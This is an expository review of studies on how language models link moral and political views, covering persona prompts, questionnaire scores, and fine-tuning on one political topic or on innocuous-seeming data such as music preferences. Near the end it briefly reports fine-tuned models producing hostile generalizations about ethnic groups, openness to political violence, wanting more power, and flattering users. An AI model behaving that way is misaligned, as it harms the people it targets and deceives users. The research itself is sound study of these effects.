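Yuan and colleagues compared models with people on two broader ethical outlooks, utilitarianism and deontology, but not on the five foundations. Utilitarianism judges actions by the overall well-being they produce, and the researchers measured it with dilemmas such as whether to throw ten people off an overcrowded lifeboat to save the other 31. Models prompted to approve of every such sacrifice scored 2.4 points further right on economics and 2.0 points more authoritarian than models prompted to reject them all. The researchers sorted human volunteers into two groups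 of 30 by which answer they gave more often, and the differences between those groups were 0.8 and 1.9. Because people didn't have to answer every dilemma the same way, the models' larger economic shift isn't necessarily an exaggeration. For deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, people and models both moved towards the libertarian left.

### Why reversing the direction doesn't remove the stereotype

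A model that knows which morals and politics usually go together can guess in either direction. Bayes' theorem gives the relationship:

P(politics | morals) = P(morals | politics) × P(politics) / P(morals)

If a model has learned how often conservatives value authority, and how common conservatives and respect for authority are, it can work out how likely someone who values authority is to be conservative. So the stereotype explanation predicts that assigning a model political views will change its moral answers, and that assigning it moral views will change its political answers. Since learned associations could produce both results, neither is evidence about whether people's moral views shape their political views or the reverse.

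The wording of the prompts makes this explanation more plausible. Even the version that presented the answers as the model's own asked it to respond based on the moral orientation they implied. Another version openly asked for a guess about someone else, by having the model play a political strategist choosing the position most likely to appeal to a voter with those answers. The social shift for authority rose from 6.8 to 9.3 in that version. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the strategist's role may exaggerate the connection between morals and politics. The model could be making a similar guess in the first-person version, with a milder effect.

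### Comparing abstract values with concrete judgements

Stereotypes might be easier to reproduce on a famous questionnaire than in judgements of particular acts. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave models the MFQ and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are short scenarios such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old, produced enough valid answers. Each model went through 200 separate conversations, completing both the questionnaire and the vignettes in each, and the researchers treated each conversation as a separate participant.

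They first measured consistency within each instrument with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here *k* is the number of items for a foundation. Alpha is high when runs that score high on one item also score high on the others. GPT-4's alpha averaged .81 on the MFQ and .72 on the vignettes, compared with .74 and .87 for people. Claude's averaged .46 on the MFQ but .91 on the vignettes.

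Nunes and colleagues then used the five MFQ scores to predict each set of vignette ratings. In people, the scores explained 17 to 38 percent of the variance, and the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. In the models, the scores explained at most about 10 percent, and usually much less. With this many runs, five irrelevant predictors would explain about 3 percent by chance. The matching foundation was a significant predictor in only two cases, loyalty in GPT-4 and purity in Claude. Claude's purity score also predicted its ratings of every other kind of vignette.

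Answers can be consistent within each instrument and unrelated between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives every authority item in the MFQ a 4 in half of its runs and a 2 in the other half. In the same runs, it rates the authority vignettes either all 4 or all 3, independently of its MFQ answers. Alpha is then 1 for each instrument, but the correlation between them is 0. Something like this could easily happen in a language model, because it writes many answers in one reply and can stick to the rating it started with. Nunes and colleagues suggest that models have learned which answers belong together within each type of text but not the concept that connects the two types.

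They call this moral hypocrisy, which seems too strong. Human participants differ in their values, whereas repeated runs of one model with no persona differ mostly by chance. As with the invented model C earlier, a missing correlation may only mean that the model's values hardly vary. The experiment does show that whatever made GPT-4's answers vary together on one instrument mostly didn't carry over to the other. Testing for a link would require comparing different models, or different personas in the same model.

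Ji and colleagues (2024), cited by Kirgis, also used both instruments, but they measured how far models' answers were from people's. Newer models' average scores do look coherent across the two instruments. Kirgis's models showed a liberal pattern on the vignettes. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* tested a separate group of 15 models on the MFQ without a persona. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 4.3 on care and fairness and 2.3 on the binding foundations, which is also a liberal pattern. This limits the earlier finding that models' default answers look conservative on moral questionnaires. A tendency to agree may explain that finding in some models, but it evidently doesn't make every model look conservative on the MFQ.

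### Personas without a political label

The main purpose of that second study, by Costa, Alves and Vicente, was to measure how much a model's moral answers depend on the character it plays. They used 100 short descriptions from an existing collection, including a retired head teacher in England, a jazz pianist and a fan of the Real Salt Lake soccer team. Almost none mention politics. Each model answered the 30 MFQ questions separately, ten times per persona, and the researchers calculated two numbers:

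- **Robustness** is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers by the same persona to the same question. A robustness of 100 means that repeated answers typically vary by .01 points.
- **Susceptibility** is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to a question, averaged over all questions. It is 0 if every persona answers alike.

| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
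|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | .75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | .81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | .66–.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | .67–.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | .70–.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | .77–.92 |

Robustness depends almost entirely on the developer, since model family accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. Susceptibility varies much less between models. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from later training and susceptibility from pretraining. The inference about robustness is plausible. The one about susceptibility is weaker, because family still accounts for 54 percent of the variation, a large share even though it isn't statistically significant with only 15 models. Comparing base models with their finished versions would test both inferences.

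Neither measure shows whether a persona's moral views fit together. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, interpret susceptibility as a model's ability to tell characters apart, and a model could do that whatever combination of views the characters held. The scores for separate foundations are more useful. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was .98 for purity, .89 for loyalty and .86 for authority, but only .63 for care and .55 for fairness. The foundations that political labels move most also vary most between characters without labels. Part of the reason may be that care and fairness scores start near the top of the scale and have little room to rise.

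### Whether loyalty, authority and purity move together

A large spread on each foundation doesn't mean that the same personas score high on all three. The published averages for three personas are suggestive:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist about Christmas | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
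| Hardcore Galatasaray football fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Skeptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

All three binding scores rose for the traditionalist and the football fan, and all three fell for the statistician. But the fan's loyalty score rose by 2.2 points and the authority score by only .6, and these are hand-picked examples. Costa and colleagues don't report correlations between foundations across all 100 personas, so their results don't test whether the foundations generally move together. They have released the ratings for every persona, so another researcher could calculate the correlations.

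Differences between models provide better evidence. Kirgis correlated models' average vignette ratings and found the strongest relationships among loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness weren't strongly correlated, but care was strongly correlated with authority and purity, which the human theory doesn't predict. Kirgis suspects that developers' efforts to prevent toxic answers raised all models' care scores.

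The 15 models' MFQ scores without a persona allow a similar calculation. Across models, loyalty correlates with authority at .88 and with purity at .65, and authority correlates with purity at .68. The six correlations between a binding foundation and care or fairness average only .16, though a general tendency to agree would have raised these too. The figures are rough, because with 15 models an observed correlation of .65 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about .2 to .9, and models from the same developer aren't independent. They suggest that the binding foundations form a group across models, but the foundations could still vary separately within each model.

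### Separating a real link from a stereotype

Testing more personas wouldn't settle the matter, even if their binding scores turned out to be closely correlated. A model can infer a character's likely politics from a description that never mentions them, as readers probably do with the traditionalist. A better test needs to change the model's own answers when the prompt contains no persona, party or moral outlook.

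Suppose researchers train a model on judgements about purity, with no political content, until it gives purity more weight by default. They then ask for its views on a subject with no obvious connection to purity, such as taxes, and separately ask it to predict how typical liberals and conservatives would answer. If its own views on taxes move right while its predictions stay the same, its knowledge of political stereotypes can't explain the change, because that knowledge hasn't changed. If its views on taxes don't move, but it can still imitate a conservative convincingly, it has learned how people combine morals and politics without combining them in its own answers.

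## Training a model on one political issue and testing the others

Several research groups have trained models on answers about one political issue, such as guns, and then asked them about others, such as taxes, to see whether the training also changes their views on those issues.

### How to run the test

The researcher needs questions on several issues, with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each. The experiment then has four steps:

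1. For each issue, remove the training examples that also touch on another issue.
2. Ask the original model about every issue and score its answers.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each issue and direction. Six issues and two directions need 12 copies.
4. Ask every copy about every issue, and subtract the original model's score from the copy's.

The results form a table with a row for each issue used in training and a column for each issue tested. The diagonal cells, where the two issues are the same, show whether the training worked. The other cells show how far views shifted on issues the model wasn't trained on. The transfer ratio is the average shift in these off-diagonal cells divided by the average shift on the diagonal. It is 0 if the other issues don't move and 1 if they move as far as the trained one. The equivalent ratio for people who read Coppock and Green's opinion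 pieces was .014.

The researcher should also train a control copy on material without political content. Fine-tuning can change a model's political lean regardless of what the examples are about, and without a control that change would look like transfer from the trained issue to the others.

### A large effect in GPT-3.5 and a smaller one in Llama

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They built IDEOINST, a dataset with about 1,000 questions on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started with Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write more. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, each in under 100 words and without naming the political side. The researchers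 then fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, each on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one topic and one side.

GPT-4 labelled the models' answers left, neutral or right. A model's score on a topic is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. Scores run from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), so a shift between two scores can range from −2 to 2. For example, 87.0 percent of GPT-3.5's original answers on the economy leaned left and 9.1 percent leaned right, a score of −.78. After training on right-leaning answers about race, 5.1 percent of its answers on the economy leaned left and 89.3 percent leaned right, a score of +.84. That shift of 1.62 is the largest in the study on a topic the model was not trained on. GPT-3.5's smallest such shift was −.08, on science after training on left-leaning answers about immigration.

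The next table gives Llama's shifts after right-leaning training, calculated in the same way from the shares in the paper's appendix.

| Trained on | Guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before training* | −.06 | −.66 | −.78 | −.02 | −.83 | .00 |
| Guns | .92 | .93 | .44 | .00 | .81 | .01 |
| Economy | .54 | 1.54 | .87 | .22 | 1.22 | .27 |
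| Gender | .23 | 1.25 | 1.12 | .24 | 1.16 | .09 |
| Immigration | −.20 | .48 | .70 | .90 | .64 | −.06 |
| Race | .45 | 1.34 | .90 | .11 | 1.34 | .16 |
| Science | .46 | 1.15 | .79 | .14 | .99 | .34 |

Llama's average shift was 1.03 on the trained topic and 0.54 on the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.5. For GPT-3.5, the averages were about 1.3 and 1.2, a ratio of about 0.9. The training topic hardly mattered for GPT-3.5. Its answers about race scored +0.69 after right-leaning training on race and +0.70 after the same kind of training on the economy.

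The small shift on science after training on science (.34) matches the training data, so it isn't a sign that the training failed. GPT-4 labelled most of the right-leaning science answers in the dataset neutral, and those answers also score .34. On all six topics, Llama's score after right-leaning training was within .02 of the score of the answers it had trained on. Some of this match may be recall, since the paper describes no separate set of test questions for the trained topic, but that problem doesn't affect the results on other topics.

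### Moving to the right or moving to the middle

Llama's off-topic shifts depend more on the topic tested than on the topic of training. They are large for the economy, gender and race, where Llama's original answers leaned left, and small for immigration and science, where its original score was near zero. On immigration, the score was near zero because the original answers were split almost evenly, with 50 percent leaning left, 48 percent leaning right and only 2 percent neutral. The test prompt probably explains this split, because it called for "a response that reflects a distinct political ideology."

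This instruction makes every figure in the table harder to interpret. Right-leaning training may have changed which side a model picks when told to pick one, without changing its answer to someone who simply asks about gun laws. That would still be a kind of bundle, since one choice would settle the answers on every topic, but users might rarely see it. Repeating the test with plain questions would show how much the instruction matters.

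Some of Llama's shifts are also movements towards neutrality. After right-leaning training on immigration, its share of neutral answers rose by 16 to 36 percentage points on each of the other five topics. It still leaned slightly left on all five, with scores between −.25 and −.06. Its score had risen on the three topics where it started far to the left, but had fallen on guns and science, where it started near zero. A general push to the right should have raised all five scores.

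Other results do show models changing sides. Llama scored right of centre on every topic after right-leaning training on the economy, and GPT-3.5 did so after right-leaning training on any topic. Left-leaning training on any of the other topics raised the share of Llama's immigration answers that leaned left from 50 percent to between 83 and 89 percent.

### Whether the training stayed on one topic

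Many political questions belong to two topics. For example, one question in IDEOINST's crime section asks whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. If a model were trained on that question as part of the crime set, a shift in its views on race would be unsurprising. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 to identify training questions related to any of the other five topics, and removed them.

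The filter has two gaps. It checked the questions but not the answers, and an answer can bring in a topic that the question doesn't mention. One right-leaning answer about global warming recommends market-based solutions over government regulation, which is also a position on the economy. The researchers also filtered only the training sets, so the mixed questions stayed in the test sets. They might therefore ask a model trained on race the question about criminal justice and count its answer as transfer to crime.

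Closely related topics didn't affect each other most, as they should have if overlap between topics caused most of the transfer. Training on science moved Llama's answers on crime and guns by .46, about as much as training on race did (.45). Training GPT-3.5 on gender and sexuality moved its answers on guns by .93 and on immigration by 1.09, though neither topic has much to do with gender or sexuality. Overlap probably inflates some results, but it can't easily explain why nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers moved so far.

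### Whether the judge measured opinions or style

A fine-tuned model might learn a way of writing that GPT-4 associates with the right and use it on every topic without changing its positions. The examples printed in the paper make this plausible. Seven of the 13 right-leaning answers, but none of the 13 left-leaning ones, begin with "While" and a concession, such as that climate change is real or that women's rights matter. A model that learned to open with a concession and then urge balance would sound more moderate or conservative on any subject, which could also explain the rise in neutral answers.

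The problem is worse because GPT-4 wrote most of the questions and all of the training answers, and also judged the results. The study could therefore partly show that models can learn to produce prose that GPT-4 labels right-wing.

Chen and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4, against three human raters on 180 answers. The raters agreed well with GPT-4 (kappas of .70 to .73). Compared with one rater, GPT-4 did well on left and right answers but poorly on neutral ones (F1 scores of .92, .85 and .42, where 1 is perfect). However, GPT-4 had written these answers for the dataset. The check therefore shows that people recognise the lean of the training material, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4 was right about the fine-tuned models' answers on other topics, where the objection matters most.

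The Political Compass Test is a better check, because people wrote its statements and its scoring formula uses only whether the model agrees or disagrees with each one. Whatever the training topic, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right. Training on gender, for example, also affected answers about economics, which a change of style alone would be unlikely to cause.

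The researchers also had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge the answers to these questions. Its labels give the following ranges of shifts across the six training topics:

| | Left-leaning training | Right-leaning training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −.71 to −.52 | .03 to .34 |
| GPT-3.5 | −.65 to −.35 | .63 to .89 |

With new questions and a new judge, GPT-3.5's shifts remain large in both directions, but Llama's rightward shifts become small. After right-leaning training on race, Llama moved by 1.34 on the economy when GPT-4 scored its answers, but by only .03 on the Political Compass questions when Claude scored them. The evidence for a general rightward shift is therefore much stronger for GPT-3.5 than for Llama. Changing the questions and the judge does not change the training answers, which still reflect how GPT-4 portrays the beliefs of the left and right.

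### How little training is enough

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama with smaller amounts of material about gender and sexuality. After training on 100 left-leaning pairs, Llama's scores on the economy and race approached −1, and its score on immigration fell from around zero to about −.7. After training on 100 right-leaning pairs, it moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly changed on immigration.

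They also mixed 1,000 partisan pairs with the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The partisan pairs made up about 2 percent of the mixture and still moved the scores on other topics substantially, so other material doesn't easily dilute the effect, although the model still saw all 1,000 pairs. Training on Alpaca alone moved Llama to the left. The main experiment had no such control and compared every fine-tuned copy with the original model, so part of the leftward shifts may be a general effect of fine-tuning.

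Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to manipulate. They compared GPT-2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5, and the larger models generally ended up further in the intended direction. But GPT-3.5 also had different training data and was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, and the researchers had to assume that it had more than 13 billion parameters. The two Llama models are the fairest comparison because they share their training data, and the larger one mostly shifted less. The researchers attribute this to its stronger initial left lean, which gave it less room to move in that direction.

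### The same test on newer models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, were mainly interested in the neurons behind the transfer and a way to reduce it, but they first repeated the right-leaning training on four newer open models. They measured transfer as the typical size of the shift on the five topics they hadn't trained on:

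RMSE = √[(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²) / 5]

Each *d* is the shift on one of those topics. The table shows the lowest, highest and average values across the six training topics.

| | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .50 | .85 | .63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .29 | .52 | .38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .46 | .65 | .56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .38 | .68 | .52 |

The same formula gives .48 to .79 for the older Llama-2-7B and more than 1.1 for GPT-3.5. So the 2023 models weren't the only ones to show transfer, but all four of these models changed much less than GPT-3.5. With 100 test questions per topic, random variation alone would produce an RMSE of up to about .14, which is too small to explain the figures. The effect of size is again unclear, since the larger Llama changed more than the smaller one and the larger Qwen changed slightly less.

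Squaring removes the sign, so these numbers measure how far the models moved but not in which direction. Zhang and colleagues also gave their judge, GPT-4o mini, only two labels, left and right. It had to label a hedged answer as one or the other, so the results can't distinguish a move to the right from a move to the middle. Like the original, their test prompt asked for an answer that reflected a political leaning, and they don't mention a filter for overlapping topics. The replication therefore shares the original's main weaknesses.

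*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) extended the design to training data that isn't openly political.

### Giving a persona one real opinion

Prompting is a milder intervention than training. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) told a model one of a real person's beliefs and tested whether it could predict that person's other beliefs. Their data came from 564 Americans who had rated 64 factual claims from "certainly false" to "certainly true" in 2018. The claims covered politics, religion, health, conspiracy theories and the supernatural.

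A factor analysis had sorted the claims into nine groups. People's answers tended to go together within a group, and the method made the nine underlying factors uncorrelated. One group covered the supernatural, including ghosts, astrology and talking to the dead, and another covered partisan issues, including gun control, climate change and the federal deficit. The researchers gave the model a respondent's demographic profile, including political leaning, and sometimes the person's opinion on one claim. They then measured the average distance between the model's answers and the person's real answers on other claims, so lower numbers are better.

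| | Profile only | Profile and an opinion from another group | Profile and an opinion from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all groups | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini, all groups | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B, all groups | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all groups | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |
| ChatGPT, supernatural group | 2.58 | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| ChatGPT, partisan group | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.34 |

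On average, giving a model one of a person's opinions improved every model's predictions of that person's other opinions in the same group, but helped little or made predictions worse for opinions in another group. Given someone's belief in talking to the dead, a model predicted their views on astrology better but not their views on gun control. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers stated the opinion in both a positive and a reversed form, so the models weren't just repeating the same point on the scale.

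The study measured how close the answers were to a real person's, not how much they changed. An unrelated opinion could therefore change the answers without bringing them closer to the person's. An opinion from another group increased Llama 3.1's error in eight of the nine groups, so it evidently did affect the model's answers.

The partisan group matters most here because its claims cover different issues. Telling ChatGPT what someone thought about gun control and then asking about climate change tests whether opinions transfer across issues, and the added opinion barely reduced the error (from 1.41 to 1.34). Even if the political leaning in the profile made the extra opinion redundant, that can't be the whole explanation, because without any profile the error still fell only from 1.43 to 1.36. The claims also have factual answers, so a model may rely on what it has learned about gun deaths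 or global temperatures, whatever the persona believes.

### Local spread and a single left–right shift

The two kinds of result imply different structures. If a model's opinions were connected as people's are, the size of the spread would depend on the correlation between the two issues:

expected change on issue B = correlation between A and B × change on issue A

Both changes are measured in standard deviations. Opinions in different domains correlated at .22 in Coppock and Green's elite sample. At that correlation, a change of one standard deviation on one issue would come with a change of about a fifth of a standard deviation on another. If two beliefs were unrelated, such as beliefs about ghosts and guns, changing one wouldn't change the other. If training moved the model left or right overall, every political answer would shift in the same direction, including answers on issues that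 are only weakly related among people. GPT-3.5's transfer ratio of .9 looks much more like an overall shift, although the scales aren't directly comparable.

Fine-tuning can have local effects as well as global ones. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and found the same local pattern as with prompting. Training on one supernatural belief reduced the error on the others from 2.58 to 1.29, compared with 2.31 after training on a belief from another group. For the partisan claims, the error fell from 1.41 to 1.25, compared with 1.35 after training on another group. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) likewise found that prompting indicated how broadly an effect would spread, while fine-tuning made the effect larger.

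The difference more likely arose because all 1,000 of Chen and colleagues' examples leaned the same way, so a model could fit them by leaning that way on everything. Chuang and colleagues trained on real answers from people who disagreed with one another, balanced so that all six points on the scale were equally common. Always answering from the right would have fitted those answers badly, so the model had to learn which kinds of people held which belief. One-sided training may therefore create a general lean as well as reveal an existing connection. A researcher could test this by training a model on right-wing answers about guns and left-wing answers about immigration. If it learned both and moved little on other issues, its opinions on the two issues would be at least partly separable.

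### Learning a finer ideology than left or right

If fine-tuning only moves a model along one broad dimension, the model should struggle to learn the difference between neighbouring ideologies. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, tested this with five American positions, which they called Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. They trained a separate copy of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B for each position. Much of the training data came from politicians' statements on 65 topics, which GPT-4o reworded as first-person answers. For every position except Center, they trained the copy on its broad side, left or right, and then on the specific position.

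Fine-tuning separated the political extremes clearly but neighbouring positions less well. On a political test scored from −100 to 100, the Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right models were 28.5 points apart, while prompts alone produced a gap of 4.2, which was not statistically significant. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, the two right-wing positions were 1.9 points apart and the two left-wing positions were 1.0 apart. Neither difference was significant.

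Paschalides and colleagues then asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress, and placed them on the same scale as real members, from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They counted a model as similar to the real politicians with its position if its score was within one standard deviation of their average. By that rule, 7 of the 15 combinations of model and position matched after fine-tuning, the same number as with prompts alone. Fine-tuning even narrowed the gap between Llama-3's two left-wing positions, which scored .11 and .22 with prompts and .26 and .28 after fine-tuning. The prompts also named the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have got many answers right by following the party.

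The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes models better at representing nuanced ideologies. Some comparisons support this, but the results are also consistent with the models having learned mostly a broad lean and only some of the detail. The results can't show whether a model adopted a position or imitated it, because the training prompts described it as having a "strong and unwavering political ideology." They also don't measure transfer between issues, because every copy was trained on dozens of them. To measure transfer, a researcher could train a model on Progressive-Left answers about taxes alone, then check whether its answers about guns moved to the Progressive-Left position or just somewhere to the left.

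## Training on material that is not openly political

The previous experiments trained models on answers that favored one side on immigration, guns and other plainly political subjects. A stricter test uses material that only suggests a political side. If a model's views come as a bundle, training it to express a taste for country music might shift its answers about prisons, much as people guess a stranger's vote from their car or playlist.

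Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat ran this kind of test in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on small sets of questions and answers, each about one subject:

- 200 economics questions, with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose
- 62 practical questions on business and finance, with the same three slants
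- 50 questions on workplace policy, with answers in the voice of a consultant concerned with equity
- 100 questions on musical taste, with answers from a fan of country music or from a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop
- 150 questions on musical aesthetics, with answers from a snobbish admirer of classical music or from someone who values every genre

Some of this material is closer to politics than the rest. The economics answers differ on what governments should tax. The workplace answers include positions on pronouns and on why women leave a company, which many Americans would call political. The country fan complains about filthy lyrics. The finance answers, on subjects such as pricing and portfolio allocation, are the closest to material that a company might use without noticing a slant.

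### How far the shift reached

GPT-4.1 was also the judge and scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A shift is again the change from the original model's score, so a negative shift is a move to the right.

The researchers define *breadth* as the range of question categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. They tested ten categories with political or cultural content, such as criminal justice, the environment, medicine and personal relationships, and eight everyday ones, such as food and leisure.

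In the paper's main comparison, right-leaning economics training moved the model by an average of −.19 on topics outside economics, and left-leaning training moved it by +.17. Each shift is nearly a fifth of the scale. Training on the finance answers moved the model 73 percent as far right and 78 percent as far left as the economics training did, and training on the workplace answers moved it 90 percent as far left. The next table averages the ten categories from a rerun in the paper's appendix, so its figures differ slightly.

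| Training material | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −.20 | −.05 | +.19 |
| Economics, chatbot tone | −.13 | −.02 | +.16 |
| Business and finance | −.13 | −.01 | +.15 |
| Musical taste | −.22 | – | +.15 |

Training on 100 answers about music moved the model to the right as much as training on 200 answers about economics. Training on academic economics data shifted all ten categories significantly, both when it moved the model right and when it moved it left. The rightward shifts ranged from −.13 on cultural taste to −.32 on criminal justice. The leftward shifts varied less, from +.15 to +.23.

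On economics questions outside the training data, the two copies moved by −.23 and +.26, which gives transfer ratios of about .9 for right-leaning and .75 for left-leaning training. Training on Chen and colleagues' openly political answers gave ratios in the same range, so the effect of the milder material was no more contained.

Some of the copies also gave extreme answers. The researchers asked eight open questions, 20 times each, about the model's views on groups or topics such as immigrants or gay marriage. The judge rated none of the original model's answers as extreme, compared with 28 percent for the copy trained on right-leaning economics and 51 percent for the country-fan copy. These extreme answers often included hostile generalizations about ethnic groups. The rate for the left-leaning economics copy was only 1 percent, but these questions would mostly detect right-wing extremism.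 That copy showed some openness to political violence when given more leading prompts.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score other models' answers during training, on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. The resulting models tended to favor left-leaning statements.

### Checks on the result

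To check whether fine-tuning shifts the judge's scores regardless of the question, Graham and colleagues included 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these questions barely changed.

The balanced economics answers are a more informative control, because training on them moved the model slightly to the right. The researchers conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with the model's usual answers, but the model may also just have moved to the middle. On economics questions, the original model scored .54, a little left of centre, and the copy trained on balanced answers scored .50. About a quarter of the rightward shift appears without any right-leaning content. Measured from the balanced copy, right-leaning training moved the answers by −.15 and left-leaning training by +.25.

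The judge was the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned, so they also ran a test without a judge. They gave each copy a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions and recorded only the letter it chose. The right-leaning copy picked the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time, the balanced copy 60 percent and the left-leaning copy 84 percent. These differences look much larger than those measured with the judge, but a forced choice exaggerates a mild lean, because a model that slightly prefers one side can pick it every time.

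On OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the change looks small. The score is the similarity of a model's answers to Democrats' answers minus their similarity to Republicans'. It was +.047 before training, +.008 after right-leaning economics training and +.072 after left-leaning training. The country-fan model scored −.058, meaning its answers were closer to Republicans'. One reason the numbers are small is that the score can't exceed the difference between the two parties' own answers, and on many survey questions the parties don't differ much.

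The shift was also uneven across the surveys. The left- and right-leaning economics copies were .24 apart on a 2020 survey about guns, but .14 apart on a survey about economic inequality. They hardly differed on race, although American partisans clearly disagree about it. This is hard to reconcile with the right-leaning copy's extreme remarks about ethnic groups, unless the model makes such remarks only when an open question lets it write at length.

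The results for Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, are weaker. Right-leaning economics training moved it by −.04 and left-leaning training by +.09. The balanced data moved it by −.06, further right than the right-leaning data did, so the judged answers give no evidence that right-leaning content had any effect of its own. The forced choices do give evidence of such an effect, because Gemma picked the left-leaning option 39 percent of the time before training, 32 percent after balanced training and 21 percent after right-leaning training.

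### Five examples in a prompt compared with training

If a model already associates free-market economics with conservative views on prisons, a prompt should be enough to bring the association out. To test this, the researchers put five of the training answers into a prompt and told the original GPT-4.1 to keep to the same style, perspective and values on every topic. They call the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from this few-shot prompt *amplification*.

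| | Economics, fine-tuned | Economics, five examples | Other topics, fine-tuned | Other topics, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −.23 | −.22 | −.20 | −.01 |
| Left-leaning | +.26 | +.22 | +.19 | +.15 |

On economics, five examples in the prompt shifted answers nearly as much as training did. On other topics, the left-leaning examples produced about three quarters of the shift that training produced, and the right-leaning ones produced almost none. Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting indicates the direction of the shift but not its size. That holds for the left-leaning data, but with the right-leaning data, prompting and training sometimes moved answers in opposite directions. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved answers .11 to the left, while training moved them .31 to the right.

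The model's default lean probably explains the difference. When GPT-4.1 is only prompted, its usual tendency to lean left and avoid extreme statements still affects its answers. That tendency matches left-leaning examples but conflicts with right-leaning ones. Fine-tuning can weaken the tendency as well as add something new. The researchers make a similar point about safety training, noting that the gap between prompting and training is largest for answers that safety training would normally prevent.

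Two other published datasets fit this account. Prompting with examples of a model claiming to be conscious produced related attitudes, such as wanting more power, almost as often as fine-tuning did (27 against 32 percent on average). Prompting with examples of insecure computer code did not make the model malicious in general, as fine-tuning on them can. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages prompting, because the economics prompts contained five examples, while fine-tuning went through 200 examples four times.

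### Mixing in ordinary data

A developer who wants a model to learn about finance without changing its politics could add unrelated examples to the training data. Graham and colleagues retrained the two economics copies on the 200 economics answers plus 200 ordinary answers about programming, productivity and household tasks. The average rightward shift on other topics fell to −.02, and only two of the ten categories changed significantly. The average leftward shift fell to +.10, but all ten categories still changed significantly.

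The researchers suggest that dilution works better against the rightward shift because that shift has to overcome the model's default lean. The ordinary answers may also have moved both copies left. Chen and colleagues found that training on general instructions alone moved Llama-2 left. If mixing cut both original shifts to 30 percent and added a leftward push of .04, the results would be −.02 and +.10, the observed values. The experiment didn't include a copy trained only on the ordinary answers, which would show whether there is such a push.

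Another possibility is that mixing reduces the spread only because the model learns less about economics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this problem with unsafe advice and with flattery of the user. They trained five open models on one subject, such as medicine, and compared how often the bad behaviour appeared there and on other subjects. The two rates followed roughly a straight line after a transformation:

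Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

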